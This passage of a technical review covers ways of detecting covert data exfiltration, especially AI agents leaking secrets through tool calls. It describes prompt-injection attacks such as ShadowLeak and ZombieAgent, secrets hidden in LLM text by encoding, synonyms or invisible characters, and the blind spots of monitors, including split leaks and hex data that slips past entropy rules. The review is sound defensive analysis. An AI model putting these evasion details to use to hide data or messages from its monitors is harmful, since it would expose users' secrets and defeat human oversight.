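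At 15.8 bytes a request, the ten users still generated about 27 kB of unexplained data per person per day, enough to hold more than 800 32-byte keys. Much of the leftover data in Borders's controlled tests came from scripts that added the exact time, the size of the browser window or a random number to a web address. Advertisements and tracking images often did this. The software had to count such values because it could not predict them, and a thief could hide data in the same places.

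In one demonstration, Borders added a 100 kB leak to a day of browsing. The leak was barely visible in a graph of raw traffic but stood out clearly after filtering. That fits the average of 27 kB, which also suggests that a leak of one or two kilobytes would be hard to see. The 98.5 percent is the share of ordinary traffic that the method can ignore. It isn't a detection rate, because Borders left the choice of an alarm threshold to later research.

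To protect privacy, the recordings also left out the bodies of webmail requests, which would have been among the hardest items to predict. The software needs to read both requests and responses, so a company would have to decrypt the traffic at a gateway or collect it before encryption.

### Hidden messages in the gaps between packets

A covert channel can also hide information in the time between packets, the small units in which networks carry data. A defender can look for such a channel by applying randomness tests to those times instead of to the payload.

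In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang (2007) ran four tests in a laboratory on recordings of real traffic and on three published kinds of timing channel, using samples of 2,000 packets. One channel sent packets in an artificial rhythm. Another reused the gaps between packets in real web traffic but changed their order. The third, JitterBug, added delays of up to 20 milliseconds to keystrokes sent over a remote connection.

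The table shows what share of each channel's samples the tests detected. The researchers set the thresholds so that the tests would flag about 1 percent of ordinary samples.

| Test | Artificial rhythm | Reordered genuine gaps | Small typing delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (largest difference between two distributions) | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity (how constant the variation in the gaps is) | 49% | 4% | 2% |
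| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

For the entropy test, Gianvecchio and Wang divided the possible gaps between packets into 65,536 ranges, each containing an equal share of ordinary traffic. Normal gaps spread evenly over these ranges and score high. The artificial rhythm put most of its gaps into a few ranges and scored low. This test therefore treats low scores as suspicious, while a filter looking for ciphertext in a payload flags high ones.

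The entropy test depends only on how often each gap occurs, so it missed the channel that reordered genuine gaps. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next gap is when the previous ones are known. Ordinary web traffic comes in bursts, which makes the next gap partly predictable. With gaps sorted into five ranges, the maximum score is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Normal web traffic averaged 1.96 bits, and the channel averaged 2.22 because reordering had destroyed the bursts.

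In this case the hidden message made the traffic too unpredictable. Very low conditional entropy would also be suspicious, since it would mean the gaps followed an unnaturally regular pattern. A defender therefore needs to know the normal range for each kind of traffic and look for departures in either direction.

JitterBug had the opposite effect on the two tests. It raised the average gap only from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds and kept most of the original pattern, so the conditional entropy test caught 4 percent of the samples. The entropy test sorted the gaps into much finer ranges, so it detected the many tiny shifts and caught every sample. A defender would need both tests and would have to accept a combined false-positive rate of up to 2 percent.

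The regularity test failed mainly because ordinary traffic varies so much. It correctly measured the steadiness of the artificial rhythm, but some harmless samples scored just as low. With the threshold set low enough to avoid flagging those samples, the test missed half of the hidden messages.

These detection rates come from only 100 samples of each kind, and the three channels are a small selection. A later laboratory study, *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels* (Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby, 2017), used ten published techniques. The 2007 entropy scores also contain an error or an unexplained change of scale. A sample of 2,000 gaps cannot have an entropy above about 11 bits, yet the average for normal web traffic is 17.8. The detection rates depend only on how the samples rank, so they may still be correct.

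Timing tests are also slow. At 1.27 seconds between packets, collecting a sample of 2,000 packets from the typing channel takes about 42 minutes, and a short password could already have been leaked by then.

### Setting limits for an agent

Daily totals could work for tool calls too. The application that executes an agent's calls could compress everything the agent has sent to each recipient that day and compare the compressed size with a limit. A weather tool needs to send very little, so a limit of a few hundred bytes might never interrupt normal work. But a single photograph sent by an email tool can be many times larger than 4 kB, so a company would probably need a separate limit for each tool.

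It would also need to define "recipient" more narrowly than Paxson and colleagues did. In DNS, only the operator of a domain's name servers receives the data, so an analyst can safely dismiss queries for Google's domains. With a tool call, the attacker may have an account on the same trusted service as the victim. Borders similarly notes that when a filter restricts which websites people can visit, a thief can still post data on any permitted site that displays it to others. For an agent, the total should therefore be kept separately for each inbox, shared folder or account, and an analyst should not dismiss a whole domain as safe.

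Borders's method suggests a way to handle random identifiers, which cause many false alarms in entropy tests. When a shopping service gives an agent a basket identifier and the agent returns it, the service gains almost no new information, however random the identifier looks. A filter that stores earlier tool results could discount the identifier, much as Borders discounted browser cookies. It should do so only when the agent returns the identifier to the service that supplied it, because sending it to anyone else may be a leak.

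The rest of an agent's traffic is harder to predict. A browser mostly follows links a website provides, while an agent writes its own search queries, messages and documents, and its next task may be unrelated to the last. Borders expected email to be harder than web browsing because most of it is free-form text, and many tool calls are also mostly free-form text. A share as high as 98.5 percent is therefore unlikely for a general-purpose assistant, though it may be realistic for an agent that fills in the same few forms all day.

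Timing tests look less promising. An agent that makes a call every ten seconds would take more than five hours to produce 2,000 gaps between calls. The gaps would also depend on how long the model spends on each step and how quickly each tool responds, so their normal range could be very wide.

Paxson and colleagues could choose a limit of 4 kB because they had years of ordinary lookups to measure the workload on. None of these traffic studies includes a comparable record of tool calls. A useful record would be large and public, and would cover many organisations and kinds of agent over several months. It would need to include the arguments, recipients and earlier tool results, with private details replaced by harmless data of the same length and statistical properties. Researchers could then count how many harmless calls each test flags and how many recipients exceed a given daily limit.

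## What experiments with AI agents found

Two experiments published in 2026 applied an entropy rule to an agent's outgoing data. Several others measured entropy, perplexity or other simple statistics on text written by language models, usually as a baseline for a more complex detector. These experiments are closer to the case of a leaking agent than the work on files, passwords or network traffic, but few tested tool-call arguments.

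### An information budget for each destination

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes software that checks every text message an agent sends. It inspects or alters each message using ten techniques, most of them arranged as successive stages. One stage, the entropy scanner, measures the message's entropy, looks for blocks of Base64 or hexadecimal, and checks how well the text compresses.

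The scanner estimates how many hidden bits a message could contain and subtracts that number from the destination's budget, which refills at a rate the company chooses. A block of n Base64 characters counts as up to 6n bits, so a 32-byte key, which takes up 44 characters in Base64, would use up to 264 bits. Once the budget is empty, a later stage, rather than the scanner, delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

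This resembles the daily limits that Paxson and colleagues set for DNS lookups, but uses a cruder estimate. Metere concedes that the scanner can also count harmless attachments and random identifiers toward the limit. A 44-character session token would count as much as the key, even if the agent were only returning it to the service that issued it.

Metere tested the text stages against nine ways of hiding data in a message and one that used timing, with 20 trials of each. The senders were scripts, not live agents. In each trial, a matching decoder tried to recover a random secret from whatever the monitor let through. Metere then calculated the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits recovered:

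I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here X is a bit the sender hid and Y is the bit the decoder recovered. The result is 1 if the decoder is always right and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

By default, the entropy scanner logs what it finds without blocking anything. In this mode, the pipeline flagged all 20 Base64 trials, but every secret got through. No secrets got through when all stages were enforcing.

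Any stage could have raised those flags, so 20 out of 20 is the detection rate of the whole pipeline, not of the entropy scanner. With so few trials, that result is consistent with a true rate as low as 83 percent.

Metere reports no false-positive rate. He says the default mode gives weaker protection in exchange for "guaranteeing zero false positives at install", but that guarantee holds because the mode doesn't block messages, not because he tested it on harmless ones. The mutual-information score doesn't measure false positives either. A monitor that cancelled every message would get a perfect score, because the decoder would recover nothing.

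The missing measurement matters most for secrets hidden in the choice between synonyms, which the pipeline also flagged in all 20 trials. The synonym stage replaces each synonym with a standard choice. If it flags every message it would change, it will flag a lot of ordinary writing. Metere works for Enclawed, LLC, whose product includes the monitor, so an independent test on harmless messages would be especially useful.

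Five of the nine ways of hiding data in a message used invisible characters, look-alike letters or the order of data fields. The first stage removes or standardises these, which stopped all such secrets in both modes without a statistical test. The monitor can also release messages at fixed intervals, which stopped the leak through timing but delays harmless messages too. Images and audio go through a separate process that degrades any file without a trusted digital signature, because Metere considers it unworkable to tell real media from disguised data by content.

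The text monitor reads only the text of outgoing messages. Metere notes that structured parts of a message need their own checkpoint, so a company would probably have to extend the monitor to cover tool-call arguments.

### An entropy rule with nothing to block

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, eBay, 2026) tested an entropy rule alongside other defences on an agent that used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send a secret to an outside server. The researchers ran each condition 30 times.

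| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send the secret | Attempts blocked | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 57% | 0% | 57% |
| List of permitted destinations | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Rules for suspicious addresses | 83% | 100% | 0% |
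| Filter for sensitive keywords | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| Entropy rule | 0% | none to block | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | none to block | 0% |

No data got out while the entropy rule was active, but the rule didn't block anything, because the agent never tried to send any. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids high-entropy values when such monitoring is active. But as they describe it, the rule checks a finished request and gives the model no warning beforehand. Attempts fell from 30 in 30 runs to none, which is far too large a drop to be chance, so something else probably differed between the conditions, such as how the software counted attempts.

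The keyword filter has a similar problem. The researchers think it was triggered in only 23 percent of runs because the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret. But a reformatted secret that got past the filter should have reached the server, and none did.

The rule, as designed, also seems unlikely to have worked. It blocks any value in a web address that is longer than ten characters and has an entropy above 4.0 bits per character. Hexadecimal text cannot exceed 4.0, so the rule would never block hex-encoded data. The 20-character sample key printed in the paper scores only 3.85, so the rule would have let it through even without encoding.

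Lan and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero, meaning that the agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages. They did not count how many legitimate web addresses each filter would have blocked, so the rate describes the agent and not the filters.

The list of permitted destinations blocked all 30 attempts, the clearest result in the table. It doesn't depend on what the data looks like. But the attacker's server was not on the list, and Lan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could send data through a legitimate site.

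### Simple statistics and the model's internal state

*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared output statistics with a probe of the model's internal state. A language model computes thousands of numbers for each word fragment it writes. The probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers that appears when the model is encoding a secret.

For the first test, the researchers trained the probe on eight of nine families of encoding, which ranged from hexadecimal to patterns in word choice, and tested it on the ninth. They repeated this with each family left out in turn. For the second test, they injected instructions to encode a secret and compared the 1,266 resulting responses with 1,050 harmless answers from two public collections. The table shows AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

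| Method | Unfamiliar encodings | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | not comparable | 0.518 |
| Share of digits | not reported | 0.874 |
| Six surface features, including entropy | 0.816 | not reported |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.818 | not reported |
| Trained neural text classifier | 0.846 | not reported |
| The same model reading its finished text | 0.903 | not reported |
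| Probe of the internal state | 0.997 | 0.969 |

Six surface features (the text's length, its character entropy, and its shares of letters, digits, capitals and special characters) did almost as well as the trained text classifiers. The neural classifier failed badly on one unfamiliar encoding, with an AUC of 0.295, which means it usually rated the harmless text as more suspicious than the encoded text.

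The paper's abstract makes output statistics look less effective than they are. It compares an AUC of 0.918 for the complete MIRAGE monitor with 0.518 for "output-only detection", but the 0.518 is for perplexity alone, and the two scores come from different datasets. On the dataset where perplexity scored 0.518, counting digits scored 0.874.

Digit counting probably did well because several of the encodings produce many digits, while answers to general questions contain few. It would probably do worse on tool calls, which often contain dates, prices and order numbers. The results don't show how useful entropy is, because Revankar and colleagues give no score for entropy alone.

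Perplexity's poor result is surprising, since most encodings in the injection test produce text that looks nothing like prose. Perplexity is averaged over the whole response, so a short encoded secret in a long answer may have had too little effect. Another possible reason is that models often refuse, and counting a refusal as an attack lowers any detector's score because a refusal contains nothing to detect. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, only 35 of the 1,266 attempts produced an encoded secret. The probe's AUC was 1.000 on those 35 and 0.640 over all the attempts.

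### Encoding for legitimate reasons

Agents also encode data for harmless reasons, such as preparing an email attachment. To see whether the probe would flag such encoding, Revankar and colleagues gave three models 46 harmless tasks that involved encoding, including explaining how Base64 works. The false-positive rate was 0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 18.8 percent for Mistral-7B and 100 percent for Phi-3.5. The probe for Phi-3.5 had a perfect AUC in the first test, where the harmless text involved no encoding.

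The zero false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-7B comes from only 46 tasks, so the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent. The paper also describes a smaller test of ten harmless tasks, in which the average scores for explaining an encoding and for writing under constraints were more than twice the alarm threshold. For Mistral-7B, adding 200 harmless encoding examples to the calibration reduced the false-positive rate to below 5 percent.

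A probe therefore shares some of the limits of an entropy test. It can detect that a model is encoding something, but it may not distinguish a legitimate attachment from a stolen password. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which customers using a commercial model over the internet normally don't have.

The researchers also tested the monitor on 126 agent scenarios, 81 of them attacks. In 43 of the attacks, the injected instruction was to have a tool encode the data. The agent's call to that tool may contain only ordinary program code, so a randomness test on the call would find little. To catch such a leak, a defender would also have to test whatever the code sends out.

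The probe's original reading had an AUC of 0.677 on these scenarios, partly because the model often wasn't doing the encoding itself and refused 27 of the attacks. A second reading, taken just before the model began its answer, had an AUC of 0.913, and the two combined reached 0.918. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the combined monitor caught 76 percent of attacks. The false-positive rate is hard to measure with only 45 harmless scenarios, since 5 percent of them is about two. If one session in a thousand were an attack, only about 1.5 percent of the monitor's alerts would correspond to actual attacks.

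In 120 further trials designed to evade the probe, the model encoded the secret correctly only six times. The probe flagged all six at its default threshold, but so few cases are weak evidence that it is hard to evade.

### Messages hidden in ordinary prose

Statistics based on perplexity did much better in *STEGOGUARD-LM*. The researchers took 104 answers from two open models and made three altered versions of each. They steered the model's word choices throughout the first, swapped a few synonyms in the second, and added invisible characters to the third.

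The detector used 17 features of the text. Ten came from the probabilities that two other language models assigned to the words in the text, including perplexity, the variation in those probabilities and the share of very unlikely words. With these ten alone, the detector had an AUC of 0.891. Adding the other seven raised it only to 0.897, and a separate scan for invisible characters brought it to 0.904.

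If the detector flagged an answer, the system either rewrote it or removed the invisible characters. The table shows how many of the 104 messages of each kind this destroyed, first with a strict threshold meant to flag 1 percent of harmless answers, then with a more sensitive one.

| Type of answer | AUC | Strict threshold | Sensitive threshold | Every answer altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered word choices | 0.986 | 51 | 104 | 104 |
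| Swapped synonyms | 0.725 | 1 | 72 | 103 |
| Invisible characters | 1.000 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Harmless answers altered | | 1 | 35 | 104 |

The strict threshold caught half of the hidden messages overall, but the average doesn't show the difference between 1 and 104. Even where the AUC was 0.986, this threshold caught only 49 percent. The false-positive rate is uncertain, since one false alarm in 104 answers is consistent with a true rate of about 5 percent.

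The synonym messages were only one to four bits long. Such small changes leave little evidence for any test, as Cachin's bound would suggest, but they also carry so little data that a 32-byte key would take 64 answers even at four bits each. The steered answers carried about one bit per word fragment, and some contained misspellings and odd capital letters, so a more careful method might be harder to detect.

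Several differences could explain why these statistics did much better here than perplexity did in the MIRAGE tests. The *STEGOGUARD-LM* detector learned to combine ten measurements, while MIRAGE reports a single perplexity score. It also compared altered and unaltered answers to the same prompts, which removes much of the variation between topics. A third of its altered answers contained invisible characters. These characters are rare in normal text, and a language model is likely to assign them a low probability.

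Rewriting every answer destroyed nearly all the messages without relying on detection. However, this is a poor option for many tool calls, because rewording a file path or account number would make the call fail. Text such as an email can often be paraphrased without this problem.

### Adding up evidence over a conversation

An agent can leak a secret in pieces that are each too small to look suspicious. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested a monitor that adds up the estimated leakage over a conversation. The monitor uses the secret itself, which a randomness test does not. After each response, a trained model compares how well the response matches the real secret and 16 alternatives, and estimates how many bits the response reveals about which one is real. The monitor blocks the response when the total reaches 10 bits.

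The estimate for one response can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, so the monitor needs at least three responses to reach its limit. Chauhan and Revankar leave large, sudden leaks to other detectors.

They tested the score on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, in which four to eight turns contained an attempt to leak part of a secret.

| Method | Conversations detected |
|---|---|
| Exact search for the secret | 0% |
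| Search for planted fake credentials | 6% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, on each turn | 12% |
| Cumulative leakage score | 90% |

The cumulative score missed conversations in which the leaks came early and the session ended before the total reached the limit. The score is also based on a lower bound on the information leaked, so a low total doesn't prove that little leaked. The compression estimates in the DNS study were upper bounds, so they are better suited to enforcing a hard limit.

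Chauhan and Revankar report no false blocks, but every conversation in the set contained leak attempts. They measured false-positive rates on 1,000 harmless prompts. A running total also needs testing on long harmless conversations, because small errors can add up.

The experiment also excluded credentials in tool-call arguments, which the researchers call a "severe structural blind spot". They recommend scoring the arguments the same way before a tool runs. The 90 percent result does not show how well that would work.

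Randomness tests can also help check whether the fake credentials in the table, known as honeytokens, look real. An agent has no legitimate reason to send a honeytoken, so finding one in an outgoing message is strong evidence of a leak. Honeytokens only work if an attacker can't easily distinguish them from real keys. Chauhan and Revankar checked theirs with several tests, including one based on character entropy.

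A filter that checks messages one at a time, with a 1 percent false-positive rate and independent errors, has a 92 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm over 250 harmless messages. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test designed to avoid this problem. The test looks for someone using a model's responses to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that define the trained model.

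The test updates a running measure of evidence after each response and raises an alarm if the measure reaches 200. If its assumptions about harmless responses are correct, a harmless sequence has at most a 1 in 200 chance of triggering the alarm, however long it continues. None of 1,000 harmless sequences triggered it, while an ordinary alarm eventually went off on nearly all of them. The sequences were randomly resampled from recorded responses, so they were less varied than 1,000 real sessions would be.

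This test caught one relatively fast leak within a dozen responses. Its success against a better-informed sender depended on the model and the speed of the leak. A similar method could combine weak evidence from many tool calls, but it would need a reliable description of harmless calls.

### What the detectors used as harmless data

The table compares the data behind the main experiments.

| Study | Harmful samples | Harmless samples |
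|---|---|---|
| Metere | 20 scripted trials per hiding method | none reported |
| Lan and colleagues | 30 agent runs per defence | none for the filters |
| Revankar and colleagues | 1,266 injection attempts and 81 agent scenarios | 1,050 answers, 45 agent scenarios and 46 encoding tasks |
| *STEGOGUARD-LM* | 312 altered answers | 104 answers |
| Chauhan and Revankar | 50 synthetic conversations | 1,000 prompts |

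None of these harmless sets contains calls that a company's agents made in normal work. Two of the studies share authors and rely mainly on synthetic data. Most of the language models were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, much less capable than those in current commercial agents. A stronger model might encode secrets more accurately but might also refuse more often, so the results could change in either direction.

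Other detectors' false-positive rates vary widely with the harmless data used to test them. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, one prompt-injection detector flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 30.1 percent of harmless tool outputs from one agent benchmark and 66.9 percent from another. Across all the detectors, false-positive rates on ordinary text did not predict those on tool outputs. These detectors check what comes into an agent, but an entropy threshold set on prose could also flag far more harmless outgoing calls than expected.

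Testing a classifier on tasks it saw in training can also inflate its score. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked agent sessions from a public benchmark. A classifier that used only tool names and other basic features had an AUC of 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, but only 0.640 on new tasks. Adding numerical summaries of what the arguments and responses meant raised its AUC on new tasks to 0.891, and a simpler type of classifier reached 0.975 with the same summaries.

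These are good results for tests that read the content of calls, but Zavrak did not include entropy or compression among the features. The attacks altered tool inputs and outputs in many ways, and most were not attempts to smuggle out encoded data. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, while all the attacks targeted one, so a classifier could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising which model had produced a session.

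A detector can also do much worse when tested on normal work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports a retest of a detector for agents that leak stored memories. The original false-positive rate came from sessions where an attack had failed. In the new test, agents using 13 models did a harmless task, recalling information from memory and emailing it to the user's team. The detector flagged 52 to 58 percent of these sessions in three of the four settings. A theft and a normal status email involved the same operations and differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector did not use.

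## What incident reports and product documents show

The agent experiments did not include ordinary company traffic, so evidence about live systems must come from disclosed attacks and vendors' documents. These can show where an agent's requests travel and what a product can open and read. They can't supply a detection rate, because researchers publish the attacks that worked, and vendors' manuals describe how a rule works without reporting how many leaks it caught or missed.

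### ShadowLeak and the position of the test

The security company Radware (2025) disclosed an attack called ShadowLeak on 18 September. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and a user's connected accounts to answer complex questions. The attacker only had to send the user an email. If the user later asked the agent to look through the mailbox, instructions in that email could make the agent collect personal data, encode it in Base64 and request a web address containing the result. The request delivered the data to whoever ran the server at that address.

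Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* dates the fix to early August, and Radware says OpenAI told it about the fix on 3 September. Radware demonstrated the attack on Gmail but said the agent could also read other services, including Google Drive, Outlook and Microsoft Teams.

The request with the Base64 block in its web address left from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the customer's network, so the customer's filters could not test it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* contrasts this with earlier attacks such as EchoLeak, which leaked data through the program on the user's side. Randomness tests are meant to find blocks like this one, and a filter that recognised it could also have decoded it and applied ordinary DLP rules for names and addresses.

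What a test can read therefore depends on where it runs and who hosts the agent:

| Where the test runs | Agent hosted by the AI provider | Agent in the company's own application |
|---|---|---|
| Company's network gateway | No access to the request | Request readable only after decryption |
| Company's application | At most a record afterwards | Arguments readable before sending |
| AI provider's servers | Request readable before sending | Arguments readable as the model writes them |

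Only OpenAI could have tested the ShadowLeak request before it left OpenAI's servers. Neither Radware's announcement nor SecurityWeek's report mentions a randomness test there, so the incident isn't evidence that such a test failed. It does show that a filter on a customer's office network gives no protection when the agent runs elsewhere.

In its March 2026 post on prompt injection, OpenAI describes a malicious email that outside researchers reported in 2025, and says the attack worked 50 percent of the time with one particular request from the user. This figure measures how often the agent obeyed the attacker, not how often a monitor noticed the attack.

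### Restricting the links an agent can open

OpenAI responded to ShadowLeak by limiting what the agent could request. According to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica story, ChatGPT would open web addresses only in the exact form it received them and would refuse to add anything to them, even if told to.

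On 8 January, Radware (2026) disclosed ZombieAgent, an attack in which an agent spreads stolen data over requests that each look ordinary. OpenAI received the report in September 2025 and patched the flaw in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026). A test that scores one request at a time has very little evidence of such an attack, so a defender would need to consider the requests together, as with the DNS tunnels.

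Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a further restriction, without naming ZombieAgent. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, which it builds with a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An agent can open an address automatically if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

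The reasoning is that an already public address is much less likely to contain one user's private data. How random the address looks doesn't matter, so a public address full of random characters passes, while a new one in plain English does not. OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search service that contains the user's city, London. The link is helpful, but it also reveals to the service where the user lives. An entropy test would not flag the word "London".

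The March post calls this mitigation Safe Url and says it also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. It adds that most attacks OpenAI knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses to send the data. OpenAI gives no numbers for either claim, so readers can't tell how much each layer contributes.

The restriction also causes false alarms. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and OpenAI asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. OpenAI cites this problem as a reason not to rely on a strict list of trusted sites, since frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. Axelsson made much the same prediction about security staff in 1999.

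OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting for people who handle especially sensitive data, in February 2026 and was extending it to personal accounts by June, according to *5th June 2026* (Willison, 2026). In this mode, the agent can browse only stored copies of web pages, so OpenAI says that no live browsing requests leave its network. If no request reaches a website, the website cannot receive data hidden in one, however the data is encoded.

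That protection greatly reduces usefulness. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode entirely, and that search results may be out of date. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and data may still leave through connected apps.

Public records of these attacks can also overstate what happened. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, says that thefts occurred before the patch. The database labels that summary as AI-generated. Radware's announcement describes what an attacker could do and names no victims, although one of its executives says that attackers are already exploiting the general weakness. Anyone who estimated how often agents leak data by counting database entries would include some demonstrations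 as thefts.

### Watching for encoding instead of measuring it

A company can monitor more when the agent runs on the company's own computers. The security company Elastic publishes a detection rule for this case, *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*, and tags it with MITRE's number for exfiltration through tool calls. The rule triggers when an AI program starts an encoding or compression tool and a connection to an outside address follows.

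Elastic's rule relies on a behavioural signal: which programs ran and in what order. It can therefore flag a file being prepared for transfer even if HTTPS later makes the contents unreadable. The rule doesn't calculate entropy, which Elastic mentions only in its advice to analysts. They can use entropy and the size of the encoded data to judge whether the data might be a credential file, browser data or a cloud token. Size may be more helpful, since a compressed photograph also has high entropy.

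Elastic says that legitimate AI workflows rarely encode data before using the network, but it gives no measurement to support this. Its list of possible false positives includes data-processing work and developers who encode files before uploading training data. Coding agents also have ordinary reasons to compress files, such as packaging a program for release. Elastic rates the alert medium severity. A company would have to run the rule on its own machines to learn how many alerts it produces.

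### What DLP products can decode

A DLP product has to decode data into readable text before it can apply its content rules. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Encoding Schemas* says that detecting the encoding is "inherently unreliable" for any DLP service, because the software has to guess it from the bytes.

That warning is mainly about character encodings, the ways of storing text as bytes. The list includes Big5 for Chinese, Shift_JIS for Japanese, and Windows-1251 and KOI8-R for Russian. The byte C1 is a capital Б in Windows-1251 but a small а in KOI8-R. A filter that uses the wrong encoding will turn the text into gibberish and may miss a customer's name.

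The list now includes Base64, which has similar problems when the text is short. For example, the word "password" is valid Base64 and decodes to six meaningless bytes. But the warning is not a finding about randomness tests, and Palo Alto Networks does not say how often its software is wrong.

Other products do not decode Base64 before inspection. Broadcom's *Is Symantec Data Loss Prevention (DLP) able to inspect Base64 encoded files?* says that versions 15 and 16 cannot inspect these files because decoding each one would take too much processing, and that the company is tracking support as a feature request. The article is undated, so later versions may differ. The limitation matters for agents because MCP messages routinely carry images and audio as Base64. A company that wants to inspect those attachments should check that its filter decodes them first.

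### Policies for files that a filter can't read

Content rules can't inspect a properly encrypted file without the key, so some vendors let companies write rules about the encryption itself. ManageEngine says its Endpoint DLP Plus can't find sensitive data inside encrypted or password-protected files, but can classify password-protected files as sensitive and apply the company's policy to them. Skyhigh Security's *Create a Classification using File Encryption Types* describes rules based on the type of encryption. Alibaba Cloud records transfers that its software can't fully scan as anomalies and suggests that staff review them.

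Rules like these can often work by recognising the file format, without a randomness test. A match is a reason for caution because the content is unreadable, but it doesn't show that the file contains stolen data. The company decides who may send such files and where. The payroll department's protected payslips will still trigger the rule unless someone adds an exception.

Clavister's *High Entropy*, an entry in a firewall manual, describes a label for traffic that may be encrypted. The firewall calculates entropy and checks for readable text, but only in sessions whose protocol it does not recognise. Without that restriction, an entropy rule would also flag HTTPS sessions. But most tool calls to outside services use HTTPS, so the label is of little use for judging them. The entry gives no threshold or error rate.

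A US patent, *ML-based encrypted file classification for identifying encrypted data movement* (2024), uses the same five statistics, including chi-square and entropy, that Pont and colleagues tested at Kent. The method gives them to a trained classifier instead of applying a fixed cut-off to each one. It then counts the encrypted files each user has moved in a set period.

Counting files makes more sense than raising an alarm for each one, because an employee who suddenly sends fifty encrypted files is more unusual than one who sends a single file. Counting would help less against an agent that leaks a customer list in one call. A patent doesn't prove that a product uses the method, or that the method works.

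Many other DLP rules look for recognisable content. Microsoft describes a product that searches files for text patterns and can raise an alert after a chosen number of matches, such as ten credit card numbers. Forcepoint's *Predefined Policies and Classifiers* (2025) lists many rules in wide, default and narrow versions, and warns that some, including those for database queries, may cause false positives.

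These documents show that vendors, like researchers, trade some coverage for fewer false alarms. For example, Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention* (2026) announced in July that its source-code detector would evaluate only whole files, because partial scans had caused more false positives. As a result, the detector stopped flagging code inside chat messages and documentation. The announcement gives no figures for the reduction in false alarms or the loss of coverage.

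### Checking whether an action was authorised

A list of approved destinations can distinguish a payment key sent to the payment provider from the same key sent to a stranger, which a test of content alone cannot do. In the eBay experiment, such a list blocked all 30 attempts to send a secret.

A stricter control checks whether the whole action fits the agent's task. After ShadowLeak, Radware recommended monitoring an agent's actions and inferred intent to check that they remain consistent with the user's goals. Radware sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but researchers have since tested a similar idea.

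*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a monitor for AI agents on shared supercomputers. Before an agent starts, AEGIS receives a task profile that lists the files the agent may read, the tools and network addresses it may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task description.

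A small program in the operating system then records the agent's actions, including the files it opens and the connections it makes. By default, it sends a signed record every second to a central verifier, which compares the record with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with each other, so it can detect when one leaves data in a shared folder and another collects it.

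Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack. AEGIS detected all four, while a network DLP filter, a file-access monitor and a strict sandbox each detected two. A program that analysed each agent's behaviour separately detected none. The team built the comparison programs itself and does not describe the DLP filter as using entropy or compression, so the result is not a direct comparison with a randomness test. Four attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate.

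AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows. If those actions were independent, this is consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as about 8 percent. Li and colleagues caution that the result doesn't rule out false positives.

AEGIS detects a violation after it has happened. On real hardware, detection took about half a second at the default setting, and by then the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. Stopping the transfer after 519 bytes would protect most of a customer database, but a 32-byte key would already be gone. To protect keys, a company needs a control that holds each request until the check is complete. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some resources may need this kind of enforcement.

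### Why approved destinations still need inspection

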